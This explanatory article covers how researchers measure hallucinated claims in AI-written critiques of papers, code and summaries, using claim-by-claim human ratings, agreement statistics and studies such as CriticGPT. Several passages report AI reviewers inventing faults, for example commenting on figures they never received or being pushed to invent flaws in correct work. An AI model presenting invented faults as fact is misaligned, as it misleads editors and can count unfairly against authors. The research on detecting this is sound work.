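# Measuring hallucination in model-written critiques with claim-by-claim human ratings

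## What it means for a critique to hallucinate about its source

A critique points out faults in another text. Language models now write critiques of scientific papers, computer code and one another's answers. Some of their statements about the original text are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. One way to measure how often they occur is to split critiques into single claims and ask people to rate how far each claim agrees with the original text. Claims that receive the lowest rating, usually worded "completely disagree", count as hallucinations.

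People want these critiques because they turn up faults that a human reader would miss. In late 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in its main track one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the participants taken afterwards. Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. Respondents also thought the AI reviews somewhat more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it does not show how many of the criticisms were true.

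In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had GPT-4 check summaries of academic papers one claim at a time and write a short critique of each claim. They then reviewed about a hundred of its verdicts by hand. Many of the errors GPT-4 had found were subtle, and they would probably have missed them unaided. But when GPT-4 reported a claim as unsupported, they agreed only 66% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the rate will differ for newer models, but readers who need help finding real faults will still have trouble noticing invented ones.

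Invented faults matter in peer review because other people act on the critique. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, give the example of a review that wrongly says a paper lacks a baseline (an existing method against which a new one should be compared). This error can mislead the person weighing the reviews and count unfairly against the paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on the text of papers without the figures, and one of them, DeepReview-14B, still wrote that "Figure 8" lacked clear axis labels. Such comments were rare, but they look like ordinary review comments, so an editor who did not know that the model had received no figures would have no reason to doubt them.

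### Consistency with the source and truth in the world

The source document is the text that a critique evaluates. A claim is the smallest statement in the critique that a person can judge on its own. Factual consistency is a claim's agreement with the source document, and factuality is its truth in the world. A claim can have either property without the other. Many papers call factual consistency faithfulness.

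Whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. Suppose a short report describes a trial of ibuprofen for headaches and doesn't mention side effects. If a critique of the report includes the sentence "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach", the claim is true, but the report does not support it. If the critic had written "The report warns that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach", the claim would be about the report itself, and it would be false. A claim can also be consistent with its source and wrong about the world, as when the report misprints the dose and the critique repeats the misprint.

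A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so a definition of factual consistency has to settle whether unsupported claims count as hallucinations. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the options for comparing a model's answer with a reference text. Write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives enough evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. The strict rule labels an answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c fails. Their factual-correctness rule does so only if R ⊨ ¬c holds for some claim, or if some specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. Both rules accept a correct answer with nothing added and reject a wrong one, but only the strict rule labels a correct answer as hallucinated for adding a true detail missing from the reference.

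The choice changes the results. Valjakka and colleagues compared automated labels with human judgments of factual correctness on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Replacing a strict prompt with one that asked about factual correctness improved agreement with the humans for most of the pairs of judging and answering models they tried. Models also have trouble applying the strict rule. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to accept statements that were true but absent from the source, apparently because the statements matched what the models had learned in training.

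In the broad sense, a hallucination is a claim that presents as fact something the source document contradicts or does not support. Studies differ on which of the two they count. George and Stuhlmüller count anything the source does not support, even if other sources do. Lin and colleagues count both review claims that the paper does not support and claims that misstate what it says. Under the much narrower instructions in *Sem-Detect* (2026), a review claim is a hallucination only if it asserts an objectively false fact about the paper and could not plausibly come from misunderstanding or faulty reasoning. Applying these three definitions to the same critiques could give three different hallucination rates.

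Readers also can't always find out which rule a study used. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summaries. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and eleven didn't make clear what the annotators had checked the text against. Most evaluations used the source text, and only seven used outside knowledge.

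The source is the natural standard for checking a summary, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that using it alone is unfair to human writers, because people more often add outside context on purpose while models more often make it up. This objection applies even more strongly to critiques. A good reviewer is supposed to bring in outside knowledge ("a stronger method has existed since 2021"), and a rule that counts every statement the source doesn't support as a hallucination would penalize reviewers for doing so.

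### Why critiques are harder to check than summaries

A summary restates its source, often a news article, so in principle a checker can trace each sentence back to a passage. To judge one sentence in a review of a scientific paper, the checker may have to combine information from the methods section, a table and an appendix. Lin and colleagues tested whether four existing hallucination detectors, built for other kinds of text, could tell whole reviews with planted false claims from clean ones. The detectors' accuracy was 0.51 or 0.52, barely better than chance. The errors were artificial and human annotators may well do better than software, but the result suggests that methods for checking summaries do not simply carry over to reviews.

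A larger difficulty is that not every sentence in a critique is simply true or false. *Argument Mining for Understanding Peer Reviews* (Hua, Nikolov and colleagues, 2019) splits 400 reviews into 10,386 propositions, about 26 per review, and sorts them into evaluations, requests, facts, references and quotes. Facts can be checked, while requests ("please add an experiment") are neither true nor false. Evaluations are harder to check because a critical claim usually joins a factual premise to a judgement about how bad something is.

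Take an invented paper on whether a phone app helps people sleep. Sixty volunteers used the app for four weeks, wristbands recorded their sleep, and an appendix explains that the researchers found the volunteers through a university mailing list. A model produces these criticisms:

| Sentence | Premise | Evaluative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "With only 60 participants, the study is far too small to support its conclusion." | The study had 60 participants. | That is far too few for the conclusion. |
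| "The authors never explain how they recruited participants, which is a serious omission." | The paper does not explain the recruitment. | The omission is serious. |
| "Because participants reported their own sleep, the results are unconvincing." | Participants reported their own sleep. | The results are unconvincing. |

All three sentences are worded with equal confidence. The first has a correct premise, so it contains no hallucination, even though someone who thinks 60 people are plenty will reject it. The appendix makes the second premise false, and the wristbands make the third false. The third sentence also assumes, without stating it, that people's own reports of their sleep are unreliable, which may well be true but can't be settled from the paper. *ReviewScore* (2025) rebuilds each criticism as an argument, with its explicit and implicit premises written out, and checks the premises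 one at a time.

The split between factual claims and judgements is less clean in practice. The prompt that *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) uses to find evaluative statements includes a warning that the evidence for a negative judgement often gets labelled as a judgement itself. Many words also combine a factual claim with a judgement. For example, "The authors ignore prior work" contains both a checkable premise about citations and an accusation.

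*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker for summaries and similar text, lists subjective value judgements as a type of hallucination, such as "This decision was a wise and fair move." That makes sense for a summary, which should not add opinions, but the same rule would flag almost every sentence of a critique, because the purpose of a critique is to judge. Lin and colleagues therefore leave judgements out and check only what the review asserts about the paper, while *CLAIMCHECK* (2025) separately scores how objective a criticism is and how far the annotator agrees with it.

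Judgements are left out because the source cannot settle them, though some may still be better than others. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) examines ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and finds that few have a reliable right answer at the time of review. It grades even technical soundness as "limited", because deeper errors may surface only years later.

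The second sentence in the table is an absence claim, a claim that the source document lacks something. These claims are rare in summaries but common in critiques (for example, that a paper has no error bars, no comparison with earlier work, or no discussion of limits). A checker can confirm an ordinary claim with one passage, but has to read the whole document, including the appendices, to confirm an absence claim, though a single passage can refute one. The label "unsupported" is also confusing for absence claims, because no passage can support the claim that something is missing. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) instructs annotators to treat such a statement as a claim about the source, which is either right or wrong.

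### From a critique to a count

The measurement itself runs in six steps, and each leaves the researcher some freedom.

1. **Sample critiques.** The researcher picks source documents and has one or more models criticise them. The resulting rate belongs to those documents and those models.

2. **Split each critique into claims.** A person or a model can do this. George and Stuhlmüller simply treated sentences as claims when they measured hallucination in summaries of abstracts, to save computation. Finer splitting can multiply an error. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a summary names Amazon where the source has Philips, and the wrong name turns up in three separate claims.

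3. **Show each claim with the source document.** Annotators often need some of the surrounding critique too. Yin and colleagues use the sentence "Its body is made of titanium", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is.

4. **Collect ratings on an agreement scale.** A typical scale has five points, from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and the annotator rates how far the claim is consistent with the source. The choice of annotators matters a great deal for technical material: when George and Stuhlmüller tried non-expert contractors on academic claims, they saw only 38% agreement between raters on the unsupported ones.

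5. **Combine the annotators.** One can take the majority or the average, or use adjudication, a further step in which someone settles the cases on which annotators disagreed. If one annotator gives a claim 1 and another gives it 3, the average is 2 and the claim drops out of the count.

6. **Count the lowest ratings.** The number of claims at the bottom of the scale, divided by the number of claims rated, is the hallucination rate.

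That last number is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Agreement scales are also less common than categories. In the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 28 evaluations asked annotators to choose a category such as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", and 14 used a rating scale. A scale lets annotators express doubt but requires an extra decision about where on it hallucination begins.

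### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two annotators read the same claim and the same source and give different ratings, at least one of them may be wrong, or the claim may be ambiguous. Either way the count becomes less trustworthy. The simplest check is the share of claims on which they gave the same label, but two people who almost always answer "fine" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its alternatives, corrects for this:

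$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. Both call 15 of them hallucinations, both clear 70, and they differ on 15, so $P_o$ is 0.85. The first annotator used the label "hallucination" 20 times and the second 25 times. By chance they would both use it on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the claims and both withhold it on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which makes $P_e$ 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. (Kappa can come out low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare, as hallucinations often are.)

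Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, and copes with missing ratings, by starting from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same pool of ratings were assigned to claims at random. Alpha and kappa are nearly equivalent for two annotators who sort items into unordered categories, though James calls them mathematically equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each category, while alpha pools the annotators' ratings. In the example above, the two differ only in the third decimal place.

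What makes alpha useful for rating scales is that the researcher chooses how much each disagreement weighs. Nominal alpha treats the ratings as mere names: a pair of ratings either matches, with distance 0, or does not, with distance 1. Ordinal alpha treats them as ranks, so that 1 against 5 is a worse disagreement than 1 against 2. The squared distance between ratings c and k is

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

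where $n_g$ is the number of times annotators used rating g. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a set of 40 ratings in which the values 1 to 5 occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. The distance between 1 and 2 is 9 + 13 − 11 = 11, which gives 121 when squared. Between 1 and 5 it is 40 − 6 = 34, or 1,156 squared. Most of the disagreements in these data are between neighbouring values, so ordinal alpha (0.815) comes out higher than nominal alpha (0.743).

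Ordinal alpha's leniency towards near misses can mislead a study that counts only the lowest rating. Suppose two annotators rate ten claims from 1 to 5. Both give six of the claims a 5. On the other four, the first annotator gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and the second gives 2, 2, 1, 1. Ordinal alpha is 0.88, above the 0.80 that *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives as the conventional bar for strong conclusions (0.667 is the bar for tentative ones). Yet the annotators never agree on which claims deserve a 1. If every rating is relabelled as "lowest" or "not lowest", alpha falls to −0.19, which is worse than chance.

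A study that reports the share of "completely disagree" ratings should therefore report agreement on that two-way split as well as on the full scale. Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 evaluations and found that 27 gave no agreement figure.

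## How annotators rate the factual consistency of summaries

Researchers developed claim-by-claim ratings mostly on summaries, and they still use different response formats. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long model-written texts. Of these papers, 26% used yes/no questions, 22% used pairwise comparisons, 22% used Likert scales (from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), 21% used numeric scales and 13% used categories.

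To see how much the format matters, suppose a news report says, "The council approved £200,000 on Tuesday to repair the bridge. Work may begin in May." A model summarizes it as "The council approved £200,000 to repair the bridge, and work will begin in May."

| Format | What the annotator decides | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does the source support the whole sentence? | No |
| Supported, contradicted or not stated | How does the source relate to the sentence? | Not stated, since the report leaves the start date open |
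| Five-point agreement scale | How far is the sentence consistent with the source? | 2, 3 or 4, depending on the annotator |
| Categories with a grey zone | Is this an error, and is it a clear one? | "Questionable" |
| Marked spans | Which words are wrong? | "will", or perhaps "will begin in May" |
| Rewriting | What has to change to make the sentence correct? | "will" becomes "may" |
| Best-worst ranking | Which of several summaries is the most consistent, and which the least? | None, without other summaries to compare |

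This sentence counts as a hallucination if annotators answer a yes/no question, but probably not if a study counts only the lowest rating on a five-point scale, because few people would call the sentence completely inconsistent with the report. Two studies could therefore find different hallucination rates for the same text without any annotator making a mistake.

### Rating a whole summary from 1 to 5

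*SummEval* (2020) is an early and large example of five-point ratings. Each annotator saw a news article with five summaries and scored every summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Five crowd workers and three experts, who had written about summarization, rated each summary. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then saw one another's ratings and reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, which raised alpha to 0.71. Part of that rise may be deference, since people who can see others' scores tend to move their own closer to them.

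The crowd workers' agreement of 0.49 overstates the quality of their ratings. Their average scores had close to zero correlation with the experts' scores, so they were agreeing on something other than what the experts were rating. In one example, they treated a repetitive summary as factually wrong. There were also very few low ratings to study, because 14 of the 17 systems averaged at least 4.65 for consistency.

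Under the guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a summary gets the lowest score, 1, if it has multiple claims that are wrong or can't be verified, and a 3 if it is mostly accurate but has one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements. A summary with exactly one plainly false claim fits neither description, so it presumably gets a 2. A 1 therefore means many errors on a scale for whole texts but a clear error on a scale for single claims, so the two scores shouldn't be compared.

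*LongEval* (2023) found that annotators of long summaries differed less when they judged small pieces than when they rated the whole summary.

### Yes or no, one piece at a time

In *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), professional linguistic annotators read a transcript of an interview or a city council meeting, roughly 1,000 words long, and a summary of one topic in it. For each summary sentence, they answered yes or no to whether the transcript stated or implied it, and wrote a short explanation if it didn't. On the material that two people had rated, agreement was low for trained annotators answering an apparently simple question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings.

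The explanations showed that annotators had called sentences inconsistent because the summary left something out or wandered off topic, neither of which makes a sentence false. The researchers therefore reviewed the explanations and removed "inconsistent" labels that didn't meet their definition. This probably improved the data a good deal, but annotators gave no explanation when they accepted a sentence, so nobody rechecked the false sentences they had missed. As a result, the final error rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

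Those rates also depend on whether the unit is a sentence or a whole summary. On the main topics of the interviews, GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors in 8.8% of its sentences but in 22.2% of its summaries, because a single inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent.

Yes/no questions can produce much better agreement than this. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators judged single facts from model-written meeting minutes, gave a one-line reason for each judgment, and reached a kappa of 0.80 for faithfulness. But in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked single facts against long medical reviews and agreed on only 69% of them, with a kappa of 0.52. The format was similar and the annotators were experts, so the difficulty of the source seems to matter a lot. Checking a critique of a scientific paper is closer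 to the doctors' task.

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) divide summaries into even smaller pieces. Their method, QASemConsistency, splits each sentence into question-answer pairs that each express a single relation. In one of their examples, a summary states that a man died of measles, but the article reports that the cause of death is unknown. Rated as one claim, the statement is unsupported. QASemConsistency separates the cause from the death itself, which the article confirms. The annotator sees the article, the summary and all the pairs for one verb, and gives each pair a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

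Three trained crowd workers judged each of 3,098 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators, was 0.67 for answers from AI search engines, 0.72 for news summaries and just under 0.8 for biographies. Cattan and colleagues cite earlier values of 0.58 for whole sentences and 0.35 for marked words. Those values came from other annotators and mostly from other texts, and some of the 3,098 pairs are very easy ("Who died? A man"), so the smaller units may not explain all of the difference.

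Better evidence comes from a comparison on the same 74 news summaries. Earlier annotators, who had marked unsupported words, judged ten of them entirely correct, but the crowd workers found at least one unsupported pair in each of the ten. The researchers examined these ten and judged that seven contained real errors, two were ambiguous, and the crowd workers were wrong about one. Having to answer a question about every relation apparently makes people notice errors they would otherwise miss.

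Splitting a summary into smaller units also changes the measured hallucination rate. In the measles summary, 5 of the 12 pairs are unsupported (42%), compared with 4 of the 5 ordinary claims (80%). Both figures are correct, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the study describes the unit it counted.

Annotators can agree well with each other and still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), several groups checked the same story summaries using different methods. Experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the ordinary annotators had accepted, but missed 11 that those annotators had caught. A count from any single method probably misses some hallucinations.

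### Answers between yes and no

Some changes of meaning are too slight to rate with a plain yes or no. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether a chatbot's response contained an argument missing from the chatbot's input. Five people judged each response, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.60. The researchers put smaller changes, such as "consensus" becoming "unanimity", in a separate class of ambiguous errors.

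In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) let annotators make such distinctions themselves. They were checking summaries of whole novels, which are too long to read just for an annotation job, so they hired people who had already read the books. GPT-4 split 130 summaries of 26 recent books into 3,158 claims. For each claim, the annotator chose "faithful", "unfaithful", "partial support" or "can't verify", explained the choice and quoted the book where possible.

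The researchers found a second reader for two books. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, but kappa was only 0.62. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 77% of the claims, because nearly all of them were faithful. The 115 claims from two books are also weak evidence of how reliable the ratings are for the other 24.

The "partial support" option affected the results more than "unfaithful" did. Readers rated 4.6% of the claims in GPT-4's summaries unfaithful and 16.0% partially supported. GPT-4's hallucination rate is therefore 4.6% if only unfaithful claims count, and about 20.5% if every claim with something wrong in it counts. These models are old and the percentages are out of date, but the gap between the two rates could easily be as large for a current model.

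*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has labels for borderline cases as well as clear hallucinations. Annotators marked suspicious passages in a summary and labelled each one. "Unwanted" meant a clear and unwelcome hallucination. "Benign" meant an addition that the source doesn't support but that a reader would accept, such as common knowledge, and "questionable" meant a case on which people might reasonably differ. Each summary then took the worst label given to any of its passages.

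Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, but when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.75 with two classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.68 when "benign" was added as a third class, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was the third class instead and "benign" was counted as consistent. Bao and colleagues take the drop as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels.

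Whether the grey labels count also affects the comparison between models. Counting only unwanted hallucinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had errors in 48% of its summaries and tied for third place among ten models. With both grey labels included it had 83% and came seventh. (The rates are so high because the researchers picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

Low agreement on the grey labels could also mean that the labels were vague. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue this in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, citing summaries that FaithBench's annotators had apparently put in the wrong class. Their alternative, VeriGray, defines the classes by logic. In the definitions, D is the document, E is knowledge of the outside world, s is the sentence and, as before, ⊨ means "gives enough evidence for".

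- **Supported:** D ⊨ s.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ ¬s.
- **Fabricated:** D supports neither s nor ¬s, and D together with E doesn't support s either.
- **Out-dependent:** D alone doesn't support s, but D together with E does.

A fifth label, "ambiguous", covers sentences whose class depends on how they are read. An example of an out-dependent sentence is a summary's claim that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six Masters titles, when the article mentions only green jackets. Readers who know golf will call this supported, but others won't. The out-dependent label lets both groups give the same answer, provided they look up what the jackets mean.

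Of the 2,044 sentences in VeriGray, about 9% were out-dependent (checking them requires outside knowledge), 15% were fabricated or contradicting, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Disagreements over a summary may therefore be mostly about how much outside knowledge to allow, and a clear rule could settle many of them. However, a second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, which catches slips but doesn't test whether two people would independently choose the same class. The out-dependent label would also suit the outside knowledge that good reviewers bring to a critique.

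### Marking the words or rewriting them

Marking spans shows exactly where an error is, but annotators have to decide where it starts and stops, and one may mark a noun where another marks the whole phrase. The marked words may also not be false in themselves. For example, a summary can wrongly give "how he got the illness" as the aim of an examination, even though the man did get ill.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese answers to general-knowledge questions in a word processor that recorded every change. Other annotators had already marked the hallucinated spans in these answers. Four people rewrote each answer, two with help from Google and two with help from GPT-4o. The researchers counted any text people deleted as a hallucination.

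Annotators picked out more tokens (words or parts of words) by rewriting than by marking. The average number of tokens picked out by at least half of the annotators was 269 for rewriting and 195 for marking. The average number picked out by every annotator was 157 for rewriting and 30 for marking. Average agreement per token was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking. These scores are not corrected for chance, and 0.462 is very poor, because two people who tossed a coin for each token would be expected to agree on half of them.

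It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from rewriting itself. The people who marked spans used Wikipedia, which is harder to search than Google, and up to six of them marked each answer, which made unanimity harder to reach. Annotators also delete some true text. In one answer, a model named the wrong film as a director's debut and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The film did win that prize, but the annotator rightly deleted the sentence because it had nothing to do with the director.

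This side effect would be much larger in a critique. In the sleep-app example, the critic wrongly said that the recruitment was unexplained, and called the omission serious. The only sensible correction is to delete the whole sentence, including the judgement that the omission was serious, which is not a factual claim. Rewriting may get people to read closely, but counting deleted words would not measure hallucination in critiques well.

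### Agreement scales against best-worst ranking

Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale, and others rarely leave them. Best-worst scaling avoids this problem by asking only for the best and worst items in a small set. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that with four items, these two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons, all but the order of the middle two. They tested the method on judgments of how positive or negative words and phrases are.

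*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared rating scales with best-worst scaling. Four models each summarized 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Crowd workers saw an article and its four summaries. In the rating task, they rated the factual consistency of each summary from 1 to 5. In best-worst scaling, they picked the most and the least consistent summary. The researchers also tried a ten-point rating scale, and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers scored the gap between their two picks on a three-point scale.

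The table reports alpha and split-half reliability. Alpha measures how much workers agreed about individual summaries. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the four models' results in two separate groups of annotations, so it indicates whether a repeat of the study would rank the models similarly.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
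|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap score | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The five-point scale did very badly on CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries were accurate and workers gave them 4s and 5s more or less interchangeably, whereas ranking forced them to look for differences. The XSum summaries varied more in quality, and the five-point scale ranked the models there about as reliably as best-worst scaling did. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) had found something similar for other qualities, with ranking more reliable for coherence but not for repetition. The ratings were consistent about which models were better (split-half reliability of 0.95 or higher), although annotators agreed poorly about single summaries (alpha below 0.3).

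Best-worst scaling can't replace a rating scale if the goal is a hallucination rate, because it only ranks claims against each other, and the four claims in a set may all be true or all be false. But the results also suggest caution in counting the lowest ratings. If most claims in a set of critiques are accurate, as most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were, agreement on individual claims may be close to zero.

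Individual workers were also inconsistent over time. When 43 of them repeated 860 judgements a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. An average over hundreds of ratings can remain reliable despite such changes, but a count of 1s is more sensitive to them, because a one-point change is enough to remove a claim from the count.

### Choices every scale has to make

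In the experiment by Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, a ten-point scale was more reliable than a five-point scale on both collections, partly because workers used the ends of the scale more. That doesn't make it better for counting hallucinations. Someone who gives a 1 out of 5 might give a 1 or a 2 out of 10, so the share of lowest ratings could fall even if nobody's opinion changed. Any comparison should at least use the same number of points throughout.

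Adding points to a rating scale is meant to capture differences of degree, but annotators may disagree for other reasons. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), annotators filled in a yes/no checklist about a summary and then rated it from 1 to 5. Depending on which quality they were rating, they gave identical scores in 69% to 75% of cases and scores within one point in 75% to 81%, so most disagreements were of two points or more. This suggests that one annotator saw a problem that another missed or didn't accept as a problem, and a finer scale would not help with either. The annotators discussed cases where one gave a 1 and another gave a 5, but a study that counts 1s would also need to discuss cases where the scores were 1 and 3.

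A neutral midpoint is ambiguous. On a five-point scale, an annotator may choose 3 because half of the claim is right, because the source doesn't mention the matter, or because the passage was too hard to follow. Kim and colleagues offered "partial support" and "can't verify" as separate options, which readers chose for 13.1% and 4.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's claims. Readers using a five-point scale could have rated both kinds of claim 3. A separate "cannot tell" button is easy to add and keeps people from guessing, but the researcher then has to decide whether to count those claims in the denominator.

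The wording of the end points matters most for a study that counts the lowest ratings. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues found that workers used different regions of the scale, especially on CNN/DailyMail. They didn't test different wordings, but clear descriptions of each point might reduce that variation. "Completely disagree" can mean "I am certain this is wrong" or "every part of this is wrong", and someone who reads it the second way will give a 2 to a claim with one false detail. It also describes the annotator's attitude, so people rating a critique may rate its judgement instead of its facts. "The document contradicts this claim" would be harder to misread.

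Requiring annotators to give evidence slows them down but makes their errors visible, as the explanations in TofuEval did. It works less well for broad claims: readers of the novels complained that they would have to quote the whole book to support a statement about its themes. An invented event is also hard to refute with a quotation, because no passage records that it didn't happen. Similarly, when a critique correctly says that something is missing, annotators have nothing to quote. Studies also need a rule about outside help. Valjakka and colleagues let annotators use AI fact-checking for support but not as the only basis for a label.

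Training usually raises agreement. Ding and colleagues made annotators pass a quiz on difficult cases first, and the two doctors' kappa rose by between 0.11 and 0.17 after they discussed their differences. But agreement after a discussion comes partly from the discussion itself, so a study that reports only the later figure would make the task look much easier than it is. In FaithBench, for example, agreement was sometimes 0 before it reached 0.75.

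Pay varies widely, and nobody seems to have tested how it affects these ratings. *SummEval* paid crowd workers about $12 an hour. *VISTA* (2025) paid linguistics students $200 for under seven hours of checking claims, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.83, but the tasks are too different to show whether the higher pay helped. Mei and colleagues found that only 29% of papers mentioned payment. Cost also limits how much checking a study can do. A second reader cost Kim and colleagues $200 to $250 per novel, so they measured agreement on only two books.

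## CriticGPT and MetaCritique: rating a whole critique or each claim in it

A critique can be false or pointless. A complaint that a paper has no error bars is false if the paper has them, while a complaint about a missing comma may be true but unhelpful. Early studies of model-written critiques asked people about both problems, sometimes in a single question. The critics in these studies, from 2022 and 2024, were far weaker than today's models, so their hallucination rates are outdated. The rating designs are still more relevant, because anyone who measures a newer critic has to make the same choices.

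### One label for false and unhelpful critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary of a tale about a king in the video game Minecraft describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the game.

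Annotators saw the passage, the summary and 8 to 16 model-written critiques of it. For each critique, they answered yes or no to whether it was "valid and helpful". The critique about Minecraft got a yes. A no could mean the critique was false or that it was true but trivial, and the label doesn't record which. In some rounds, annotators also marked critiques that were "clearly helpful", and gave the helpful ones a severity and a category. But the categories (coverage, accuracy, coherence and other) describe what is wrong with the summary, so "accuracy" refers to factual errors in the summary, not in the critique.

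The share of "no" answers is therefore at best an upper limit on the hallucination rate. It is not even that if annotators answered "yes" to useful critiques that contained a false detail. The model also had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, which encouraged it to invent flaws.

One experiment came closer to measuring truth. People wrote critiques of summaries, with or without suggestions from the model. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques written with the model's help and 73% of those written without it. With help, people also found more valid faults, 0.96 per summary against 0.62, so the suggestions apparently didn't lead them to make many more bad criticisms.

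It is hard to say what was wrong with the rejected critiques. Some were probably false, since the instructions were to read only as much of the passage as the task required. Others may have been true but too minor in the view of the judges, who were evaluating criticism of their own writing. When annotators compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

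Saunders and colleagues also tested critiques of simple sums. The critic had to name a wrong digit and its correct value, and a program could mark the critique right or wrong. The researchers had no such check for summaries, and they warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

### Six questions about each critique

Two years later, OpenAI researchers asked raters about false criticisms and trivial ones in separate questions. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs guide its training. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that the critics had known faults to find. They also tested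 the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier annotator had caught.

A CriticGPT critique usually has several comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code. Contractors saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each critique. They rated every critique from 1 to 7 on six questions.

| Subject | Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
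|---|---|---|---|
| Known bug | "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | "Are there any clear and severe problems that the critique missed?" | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Nitpicks | "Does the critique have ≥ 1 NITPICK?" | No | Yes |
| Hallucinated problems | "Does the critique have ≥ 1 FAKE PROBLEM?" | No | Yes |
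| Length | "How concise is this critique?" | Very wordy | Very concise |
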